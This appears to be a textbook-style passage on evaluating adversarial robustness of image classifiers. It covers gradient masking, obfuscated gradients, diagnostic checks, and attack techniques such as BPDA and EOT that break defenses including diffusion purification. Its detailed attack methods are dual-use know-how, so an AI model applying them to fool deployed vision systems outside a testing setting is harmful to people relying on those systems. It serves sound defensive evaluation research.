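Gradient masking can make an attack fail even when the attacker has full access to the model. In the distillation experiments, the attacker used the defended network's own gradients and still failed. When Papernot and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attacker using a surrogate model knew much less than the direct attacker but did better in three of the four comparisons. An attacker with full access could also have trained a surrogate, so the direct attacker did worse only because they used that access poorly.

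The two kinds of failed test need different repairs. The zero-knowledge attack on Grosse and colleagues' extra-class detector found images that fooled the undefended classifier. It failed against the detector because it was optimized against that classifier instead of the defended model, so more optimization steps would not have helped. The attack on the distilled network did target the defended model, but it used a loss whose gradient had vanished, so knowing more about the parameters would not have helped the attacker.

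Knowing how a defense works can still help an evaluator repair the attack. Someone who knows that a network was trained at a temperature of 100 can guess that its logits are too large and divide them by 100. But the evaluator has to think of doing so, and reporting that the attacker had "white-box access" does not show whether anyone did.

Whether a gradient counts as masked also depends on the attack. The same distilled network gives a useful gradient to an attack on its logits but not to one on its probabilities. Gradients can also be more or less useful, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues against treating masking as a yes-or-no property of a network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) also allows for degrees, since it defines masking by how well the local gradient lines up with the direction of the nearest adversarial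 examples. It describes masking as one of the most common reasons defenses look effective before someone breaks them.

A small gradient does not prove masking, because a robust network should also respond weakly to small changes. The difference is whether adversarial examples exist within the budget. Finding some with another method proves that the gradients were masked, but finding none could mean that the second method also failed. Gradient-free attacks are a natural choice for this check, although *Measuring the False Sense of Security* points out that they often need a lot of computing power and careful tuning.

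Masking can also arise in models that weren't built as defenses. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies whether it occurs in networks trained with differential privacy, which adds randomness during training to limit how much a model reveals about any one person's data. An evaluator who suspects masking only when a paper proposes a defense could miss it in these networks.

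### Masking without an attack: the CLEVER score

Since an attack can fail for so many reasons, some researchers have tried to measure robustness without running one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It estimates how far an input must move before its label can change, based on how steep the network's output is nearby. For the correct class $c$ and another class $j$, the calculation is

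$$\frac{Z(x)_c - Z(x)_j}{\max_{x'} \left\|\nabla\left(Z(x')_c - Z(x')_j\right)\right\|}$$

where $x'$ ranges over the points around $x$. If the correct class leads by 10 and the gap never shrinks faster than 20 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.5. Computing the true maximum is too hard for a large network, so CLEVER samples gradients at random points and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the maximum from them.

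The scaling problem in distillation does not affect the score. Multiplying the logits by 100 turns 10 divided by 20 into 1,000 divided by 2,000, which is still 0.5. But Goodfellow showed that gradient masking can distort the score in other ways. One of his examples uses a staircase function, which is flat except where it jumps from one level to the next.

Suppose a designer rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels before the image enters the network. Ordinary image files already use those levels, so the network's outputs for them do not change. Changes too small to alter a pixel's rounded level have no effect, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point. The estimated maximum slope is then also zero, which makes the score infinite. An attacker who moves pixels by whole levels can still change the label as easily as before.

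Goodfellow also described numerical problems that distort the CLEVER score. He concluded that CLEVER has the same flaw as attack-based tests and does not provide a true lower bound on the change needed to fool a model. Such a bound would have to hold for every network, including those whose sampled gradients are unrepresentative.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded later that year. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) proposed combining the score with BPDA, which replaces a component such as the rounding step with a differentiable function when computing gradients. The score can then measure the network behind a non-differentiable input transformation, as they showed on a large ImageNet model.

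Their method works on the staircase example if the evaluator recognizes the component hiding the gradient and chooses a reasonable substitute. When masking results from training, as in the one-step case, there is no separate component to replace, so it is less clear what to substitute. CLEVER's random sampling may help there, since it measures gradients away from the original image, but the result would still be an estimate from a limited number of points.

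## Obfuscated gradients: three kinds and five warning signs

One-step training can leave a network with misleading gradients that nobody intended. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues gave the name "obfuscated gradients" to gradient masking that follows necessarily from how a defense is designed. They wanted a separate term because the defense's creator has hidden the gradient information in these cases, whereas in one-step training the network learns to hide it.

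Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated even when the designer broke gradient descent by accident. The important distinction is whether the masking would appear whatever parameters training produced. A defense that turns every pixel fully black or fully white has a gradient of zero for any parameters. With one-step training, masking can differ between networks trained the same way. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Carlos Gomes trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step examples with a budget of 8/255. One network kept 27.5% accuracy under PGD, about as much as a network trained on PGD examples. Another kept 73% under a one-step attack and 0% under PGD.

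The line is harder to draw for numerical problems. In defensive distillation, the final temperature change is part of the design, but it causes trouble only because training has produced huge logits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a similar fault in networks that were built to read voting ballots, not to serve as defenses. After training, two of the networks were often so confident in their answers that the arithmetic ran out of precision and the computed gradients were zero. Athalye and colleagues count numerical instability as a cause of obfuscated gradients, so the same fault can fall on either side of their line, depending on whether one blames the design or the training.

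The distinction is still useful for repairing an attack, because masking that a network learns in training leaves no separate component to replace.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Suppose a defense turns pixels above 0.5 white and all others black. Changing a pixel from 0.40 to 0.45 has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, but changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 turns the pixel from black to white.

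Gradients can also shatter when every operation is differentiable. Suppose the loss depends on a pixel's brightness $b$ as follows:

$$L(b) = b + 0.1\sin(100b)$$

Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss from 0 to about 0.95, so the attacker should make the pixel brighter. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(100b)$, which is negative at nearly half of all brightness levels. At those levels, an attacker who follows the gradient makes the pixel darker.

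Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices while classifying. Suppose a defense picks network A or network B with equal probability for each classification. For one pixel, the slope of the loss is +3 in network A and −1 in network B. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. An attacker who computes the gradient only once has a 50% chance of getting network B and darkening the pixel.

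Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defenses that run a network many times, feeding each output into the next run. Suppose a defense cleans an image by moving it halfway toward the nearest of several stored images, and repeats this 200 times. Each pass halves the effect of a tiny change to the input, so the full run multiplies that effect by about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. A larger change could still change the label by making a different stored image the nearest. If each pass doubled the effect instead, the gradient would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store.

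One defense can have several of these problems. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defense that randomly switched off units and also divided by numbers very close to zero, which made its gradients explode.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking. Each breaks a rule that holds when the attacks are working properly.

A one-step attack should not find more adversarial examples than an iterative attack with the same budget. The iterative attack can recompute the gradient and change direction, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.

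A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one either, since extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker. Athalye and colleagues noticed this warning sign in the published results for thermometer encoding, which converts pixel values into strings of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another model.

An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else. Some limited budgets also put a ceiling on accuracy. On MNIST, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same solid grey, so no classifier can be more than about 10% accurate under that attack. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a paper that claimed over 60% accuracy at this budget. The paper also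 reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then revised the defense twice, and he broke each revision by changing or removing a single line.

If a gradient-based attack finds no adversarial examples within the budget, random search should not find any either. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points. Finding none this way is only weak evidence against obfuscated gradients, because if one in a million allowed images is adversarial, 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including one.

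Finally, raising the budget should never make an attack less successful, because every image allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. A much larger budget should produce many more successes, unless the attack already succeeds nearly every time. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a network on which a standard attack's success rate did not rise steadily with the budget.

### False alarms and missed cases

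Athalye and colleagues caution that these behaviors may not perfectly characterize every case of masking. Each sign shows only that an attack performed badly, and masking is one possible reason. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of 0.031 runs PGD for ten steps of 0.001. PGD can then change each pixel by at most 0.01, while the fast gradient sign method changes it by the full 0.031. The one-step attack could easily succeed more often than PGD even if the network's gradients are useful. That would be a false alarm, and the evaluator would only need to increase PGD's step size.

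A missed case is a masked model that shows none of the signs. Gomes tested two CIFAR-10 networks that come close to this. Rahul Rade provided one, which used gradient clipping to limit the size of each training update. The other was Feature Scatter, a published defense. AutoAttack, in the last row, is a standard suite of several attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy left, gradient clipping | Accuracy left, Feature Scatter |
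|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 87.0% |
| One step, budget 8/255 | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 11.5% | 67.5% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 4.0% | 61.5% |
| PGD, no limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black-box, budget 8/255 | 41.0% | 67.0% |
| AutoAttack, budget 8/255 | 0.0% | 39.0% |

In both columns, PGD beat the one-step attack, did better with a larger budget and always succeeded without a limit. The black-box attack was much weaker than PGD against the network with gradient clipping and only half a point stronger against Feature Scatter. An evaluator checking these four signs would have found almost nothing wrong, yet AutoAttack reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy by another 28.5 points.

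Gomes classified both networks as masked because of a sign he added himself, a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and under stronger ones. But this sign can mislead too, since an undefended network in the same experiment kept 43% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0% under PGD.

### Checking the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) later proposed six automated checks that test directly for faults in the attack, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*.

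| Indicator | When it is positive |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among points extremely close to the image |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that was not one |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps |
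| Transfer failure | The attack fools a surrogate but not the defended model |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on its changes |

Only the first two directly examine the loss surface around the image. The silent-success check exposed a bug in the four most popular Python attack libraries, whose PGD code returned the last image of the search instead of the best one.

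Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses, chosen because their original evaluations were known to be wrong. One, a network with a very noisy loss surface, had kept 67% accuracy in its original evaluation. Four of the six indicators were positive, and for 23% of the images the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it. After they repaired the attack, accuracy fell to 9%. Another defense's accuracy dropped from 48% to 0% when they ran PGD for 100 steps instead of ten, so its original evaluation had stopped too early. All six indicators were negative for an undefended network and for an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy.

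Pintor and colleagues warn that negative results on all six indicators do not rule out a stronger attack. Positive results also need care. An unlimited attack failed on some images for each of the six well-regarded published models they checked, and they concluded that all six models' evaluations were unreliable.

This conclusion may be too strong. Pintor and colleagues' unlimited attack failed on three or four of ten images for a model by Carmon and colleagues, but Gomes reported that his own unlimited attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 0%. The model kept 57% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 55% and 59% that Pintor and colleagues had measured with two ordinary attacks. The indicator had revealed a weakness in their unlimited attack, but the model's reported robustness was apparently about right.

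Another approach is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by planting adversarial examples in the defended network:

1. Sample random points near a natural image and other random points at the edge of the budget.
2. Replace the network's last layer with a new one, trained to separate these two groups perfectly. The rest of the network stays the same.
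3. Run the original attack on the natural image. The points at the edge now count as adversarial examples, so a competent attack should find one.
4. Run a random search with about as many tries, to see how hard the problem is.

The attack in the original evaluation failed this test for 11 of 13 published defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defense could still be robust. Even an attack that passes might miss adversarial examples in the original network, because the test problem is artificial.

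Detectors need an extra test, because an attack that ignores the detector could pass the usual one if the detector rarely rejects anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reverse test, in which the attack must find a planted example that the detector flags. An attack has to take the detector into account to pass both tests.

### Measuring masking by degree

These tests mostly give yes-or-no answers. Gomes tried several numerical measures of how badly a network masks its gradients. The two that worked best use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes to an image point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One compares the change made by a one-step attack with PGD's final change. The other, called PGD collinearity, compares the changes at successive steps of PGD to measure how much the attack has to correct its direction.

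On the comparison between one-step and PGD changes, a network trained on PGD examples scored 0.72. Feature Scatter scored 0.48, the network with gradient clipping scored 0.12, and the one-step network that PGD had reduced to 0% accuracy scored 0.07.

However, an undefended network scored only 0.06, even though PGD fooled it every time. A low score means the gradient changes direction quickly, which suggests masking only if the network also resists attack. Scores also depend on the network's architecture, so Gomes recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same design. He chose the two measures partly because they tracked the accuracy gap between one-step and stronger attacks. That gap is closely related to what they measure, so the agreement is weak evidence that they detect masking in general.

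### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense that combines randomness with an unusual voting rule. It makes four versions of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, and randomly adds noise, shifts the picture and alters its contrast and color. The network receives all four versions at once. Classifiers attached to its inner layers then score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

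1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no single layer dominates.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. Take the median of what is left for each class, or another fixed rank such as the third highest.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their model, without adversarial training, had robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They measured this using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Attacks on the model also produced images that looked to people like the target class. They took this as a sign of good vision, and hypothesized that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

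They noted that the layer that determines a class's score changes as the attacker raises that score, and considered this an obstacle for attackers. It also limits what the gradient can show. Leaving out the subtractions, suppose three layers give the attacker's class scores of 1, 4 and 6. The median is 4, so the gradient shows only how to raise that layer's score. Once that score passes 6, a different layer supplies the median, and raising the original layer's score further has no effect.

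Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the randomness and the voting rule caused severe masking. Their plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. Pintor and colleagues' check for unstable predictions is designed to detect this kind of variation, so it would probably have been positive. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test also revealed the masking, since the attack found the planted example only about 60% of the time. But an evaluator who relied on an unlimited attack to detect masking would have missed this case.

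They then designed an attack for this defense, with the usual budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected it in a later version, retitled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The bug had exaggerated the attack's success, but the corrected attack still removed most of the claimed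 robustness.

Fort also objected that they had attacked a small demonstration model. With a stronger version and a correctly limited attack, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He gave no exact figure, but a result just above 20% would be less than half of the original 48%. He conceded that the defense was somewhat vulnerable.

He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures. He showed a lecture audience an altered image of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. People choosing from a short list of classes mostly agreed with the model. If many attacks are like this, the standard budget is too large for a fair test. But two images and a short list of answers cannot show how common such attacks are, and the original claim of 48% used the standard budget.

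The case also counts against using recognizable attack images as evidence of robustness, because a model with badly masked gradients produced them.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One defense, Hyperprior, lost its robustness under adaptive attacks, as a model with masked gradients would. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little robustness. PGD with the true gradient was usually the best attack against it or close to the best, which suggests that the defense's gradients were useful. At a budget of 16/255, however, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, so the defense may mask its gradients more at larger budgets.

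Some designers now check for masking when they propose a defense. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the actual change in loss over a tiny distance on either side of the image. The two nearly agreed, and the paper concludes that the gradients are informative and not masked.

Agreement does rule out some numerical errors, but a gradient can be accurate and still misleading. In the earlier example with $L(b) = b + 0.1\sin(100b)$, the steepest downward slope is −9. Estimating it from the loss 0.001 to either side gives −8.98, yet both values would send the attacker in the wrong direction.

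*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defense that deliberately misleads attackers who cannot see the model and have to estimate gradients from its scores. An attacker can remove random noise in the scores by averaging many queries. This defense instead shifts the estimated direction consistently, so averaging does not remove the error. It did better than two rival defenses against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. Both attacks relied on the altered scores, so the comparison does not cover an attacker who transfers examples from a surrogate model.

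*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that no single procedure yet handles masking across deterministic and randomized defenses, models that combine images with text, and AI agents. It also cites evidence of masking in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, where certain training settings made the network look more robust than it was.

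## BPDA and EOT: computing a usable gradient through a defense

An attacker who discovers that a defense hides its gradient still needs a direction in which to change the image. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described three ways to find one. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces a component that has no useful gradient. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over the defense's randomness. Reparameterization avoids differentiating a long computation by searching over a different set of variables.

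### A substitute for the missing gradient

Many defenses put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor might round the pixel values or compress the image. It has to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, or the classifier would mislabel them, so $g(x) \approx x$.

Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the system to get the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the operations along the way. Writing $u$ for the preprocessor's output, the chain rule gives

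$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(f(u))\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here $J_g(x)$ is a table of slopes showing how much each output value of $g$ changes with each input value. For rounding, these slopes are zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero there too, even if the classifier's own gradient (the right-hand factor) is useful.

Since $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest repair is to pretend, on the backward pass only, that $g$ returns its input unchanged. That function, the identity, has a slope of 1, so the left-hand factor drops out:

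$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u))\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In practice, the attacker runs the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the resulting image, and uses it to change the original image.

Suppose a defense rounds a pixel down to the nearest tenth, and the classifier changes its label when it receives a value above 0.55. A pixel at 0.57 becomes 0.5, so the label stays the same. The true derivative is zero, because a slightly brighter or darker pixel still becomes 0.5. But according to the classifier's gradient at 0.5, a brighter pixel would raise the loss. Brightening the pixel by 0.05 takes it to 0.62, which rounds down to 0.6, and the label changes.

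A step of 0.02 would reach only 0.59, which still becomes 0.5. But the attacker keeps the unrounded value, so a second step reaches 0.61 and changes the label. If the attacker saved the rounded value after each step, the small steps would never add up.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, had already used this substitution to train networks containing units that output only 0 or 1. They called it the straight-through estimator and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. They warned that the estimate is biased, meaning that its errors do not average out. Its sign is correct for a single layer of such units but may be wrong when the gradient passes back through more layers. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of a sigmoid curve, but got better results without this step.

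### The general form of BPDA

BPDA applies the same idea to any component of a network. The attacker chooses a differentiable function $\hat g$ that approximates $g$ and uses its slopes in place of the real ones:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx J_{\hat g}(x)^\top \, \nabla_u L(f(u))\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The identity cannot serve as $\hat g$ if a component's output has a different format from its input. Thermometer encoding, for example, compares each pixel with several thresholds and outputs a 0 or 1 for each threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold.

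BPDA can also help when a component is differentiable but its gradient is misleading. In the earlier example of $b + 0.1\sin(100b)$, using $b$ as the substitute gives a slope of 1 everywhere, which gives the right direction for a large move.

The attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass. If they also used it on the forward pass, they would be attacking a different system. In the rounding example, the classifier without its preprocessor already changes its label at 0.57. An attack on that system would stop there and count as a success, but the real system would round the pixel to 0.5 and keep the original label. Running the real defense on the forward pass gives the attacker the real label and the classifier's gradient at an image the classifier actually receives. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes made their attack many times less effective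 against one defense from 2018 and completely ineffective against another.

BPDA's gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than it would with exact gradients. A bad enough substitute can make the attack fail. Suppose a defense turns every image into its photographic negative, $g(x) = 1 - x$, and feeds it to a classifier trained on negatives. The correct slope is −1, so an attacker who substituted the identity for $g$ on the backward pass would move every pixel in the wrong direction. The evaluator might then report high robust accuracy for a defense that adds no robustness. This mistake is easy to spot with a negative, but harder when the preprocessor is a large neural network.

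### EOT and its origin in physical objects

A preprocessor can also make random choices, which BPDA does not address. The usual technique for this comes from research on fooling cameras. An image that fools a classifier on a computer often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore optimized an image's average success over a distribution $T$ of random transformations, such as rotations and changes in lighting:

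$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\Big]$$

The first term is the log-probability of the target label $y'$ for the transformed image. The second term keeps the altered image close to the original. It measures the distance between them after the transformation, because the classifier receives the transformed image. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

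For solid objects, they changed the surface's color pattern and treated rendering the object from a random viewpoint as the transformation. At each step, they averaged the loss over 40 views. Each new view took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 32 from the previous step.

They used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier would label "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. A printed baseball designed to be labeled "espresso" got that label in 59 of 100 photographs. In simulation, altered flat images received their target label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the input.

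A randomized defense also applies a transformation drawn from a distribution, except that the defender chooses the distribution. The attacker knows $T$ but not the next draw, so the task is again to find one input that works for most draws. The gradient to follow is

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)))$$

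The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as long as the probabilities of the random choices do not depend on the image.

The approximation on the right replaces the full average with an average over $k$ random draws. The attacker makes new draws at every step, because an image optimized against a small fixed set may fool the model only on those draws. Athalye and colleagues found this fault in one defense's original evaluation.

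### How many samples are enough

Suppose that, for one pixel, a random gradient is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The true average is +0.2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its success depends on how often the sample average has the wrong sign.

| Samples averaged | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 21 | 17% |
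| 101 | 2% |

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. If the probability of +1 were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the true average would be a tenth as large, and the attacker would need roughly 10,000 samples to get the error down to 2%.

Taking many steps also averages out some of the noise. With one sample per step, an attacker who takes 100 steps can expect about 60 to go the right way and 40 the wrong way, a net gain of 20 steps.

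*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) proposes a randomized defense and tests it with 10 samples per step, because a pilot study found no significant gain from using more. Ten may have been enough for that defense. But in the example above, going from 11 samples to 21 lowers the error only from 25% to 17%, which a small pilot could easily miss. A pilot that also tried 100 or more samples would be more convincing.

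*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) studied defenses that randomly transform the input before classification. It found that most of them have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD, so an evaluator may be able to break them without EOT, using only one sample of the transformation per gradient step.

In slides on the work, Gao describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A transformation that hardly affects the model's answers on ordinary images is also unlikely to disturb an attack much. In the earlier example, the gradient for each pixel might have the right sign in 95% of draws instead of 60%, so a single sample would usually be right.

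Gao notes that randomness still makes black-box attacks harder. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) is more critical. It finds that randomness is often unnecessary for a defense's robustness and can make the defense more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. It recommends also testing a version of the defense without randomness. If that version is just as robust, the evaluator can drop the randomness and avoid sampling error.

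### Searching over different variables

Some defenses run an optimization of their own on each image, for example to find the closest image that a generative model can produce. Differentiating through every step of that inner search can make the gradient vanish or explode. Reparameterization avoids this by writing the attacker's image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

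This condition means that the defense leaves every image made by $h$ unchanged. Therefore, $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attacker can search for a good $z$ without differentiating $g$.

For example, suppose a defense repeatedly adjusts a two-pixel image until both pixels have the same brightness. The attacker can use $h(z) = (z, z)$, since the defense leaves such images unchanged. If the original is (0.50, 0.50) and the classifier changes its label when both pixels are above 0.55, the attacker can change the label by raising $z$ to 0.56.

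The altered image also has to stay close to the original $x_0$, so the attacker minimizes

$$\|h(z) - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(h(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label and $c$ sets the balance, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The condition has to hold for the defense as implemented. One 2018 defense replaced each input with the closest match it could find among an image generator's outputs. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among those outputs, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The real search changed them slightly, so they no longer fooled the system. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which worked only about half the time.

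Reparameterization also restricts the attacker to images that $h$ can produce. If the search finds none that are adversarial, adversarial examples may still exist elsewhere within the budget.

### Using BPDA and EOT together

If a preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker needs both techniques. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Make $k$ random draws and run the real defense forward on the current image with each.
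2. Compute the classifier's gradient at each of the $k$ resulting images.
3. Pass each gradient back through the substitute. With the identity, this changes nothing.
4. Average the $k$ gradients, change the image in that direction, and apply the budget.

After the last step, the evaluator should measure success on new draws, because the search may have fitted the image too closely to the draws it used.

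Simple substitutes still work well against simple preprocessors. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. When the attacker was unaware of the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. An attack using BPDA lowered accuracy with compression to 8.3%, and one using EOT with only two draws per step lowered accuracy with noise to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are much too large to be due to chance.

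### The dispute over diffusion purification

Both techniques have been harder to apply to defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of it at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed the best-known of these defenses, DiffPure. It first adds random noise $\eta$ to the incoming image:

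$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

At the setting used for most CIFAR-10 tests, $\alpha$ is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Pixels in these models run from −1 to 1, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is roughly five times the budget. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, which should remove the perturbation too, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

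Backpropagation normally stores the result of every step, so a long purification needs more memory than most computers have. Some earlier evaluations of purification therefore used approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to reconstruct the intermediate images instead of storing them. When AutoAttack used this method with 20 EOT samples, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, more than five points above that of the best comparable adversarially trained model.

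Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether these gradients were good enough. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead shortened the purification so that it removed the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, and backpropagated directly through the short version. They call this approximation of the purification a surrogate process, which is different from a surrogate model of the classifier.

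The results below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Evaluation | Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | Substitute for the purifier | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Substitute for the purifier | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
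| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened purification | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Shortened purification | 46.84% |

With PGD, changing only the gradient computation lowered accuracy by more than 27 points. BPDA was the weakest attack tested. It was also weaker against GDMP, another diffusion defense, which kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA and 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. Many designers had considered BPDA the strongest available adaptive attack on purification, partly because it avoids differentiating the defense, so the accuracies they reported were far too high.

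*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the identity is a good substitute for blurring and JPEG compression because they leave an image nearly unchanged. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity's gradients do not match theirs.

Lee and Kim recommended backpropagating through the full purification where possible, and using their shortened version otherwise. Checkpointing makes the full calculation possible by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest when needed. *ADBM* (2024) notes that the shortened version did not give the full gradient, and judges an earlier attack to be an insufficient test even though it used checkpointing.

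#### How much of the robustness is randomness

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, varied the number of EOT samples per step in a 20-step PGD attack. Increasing it from one to ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%. So Gao and colleagues' finding that standard PGD is enough for most random preprocessors does not seem to extend to diffusion purifiers, which add far more randomness.

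Liu and colleagues then gave the attacker the actual random values that the defense would use. A DiffPure-style defense that adds noise only at the start lost nearly all of its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A version that also adds noise during cleaning kept a significant part of its robustness when the attacker knew only one of the two sets of noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. Liu and colleagues conclude that these defenses mostly rely on randomness to keep attackers from finding the best direction, and do little to remove perturbations. This fits an earlier result from Nie and colleagues, in which DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they made the cleaning stage deterministic.

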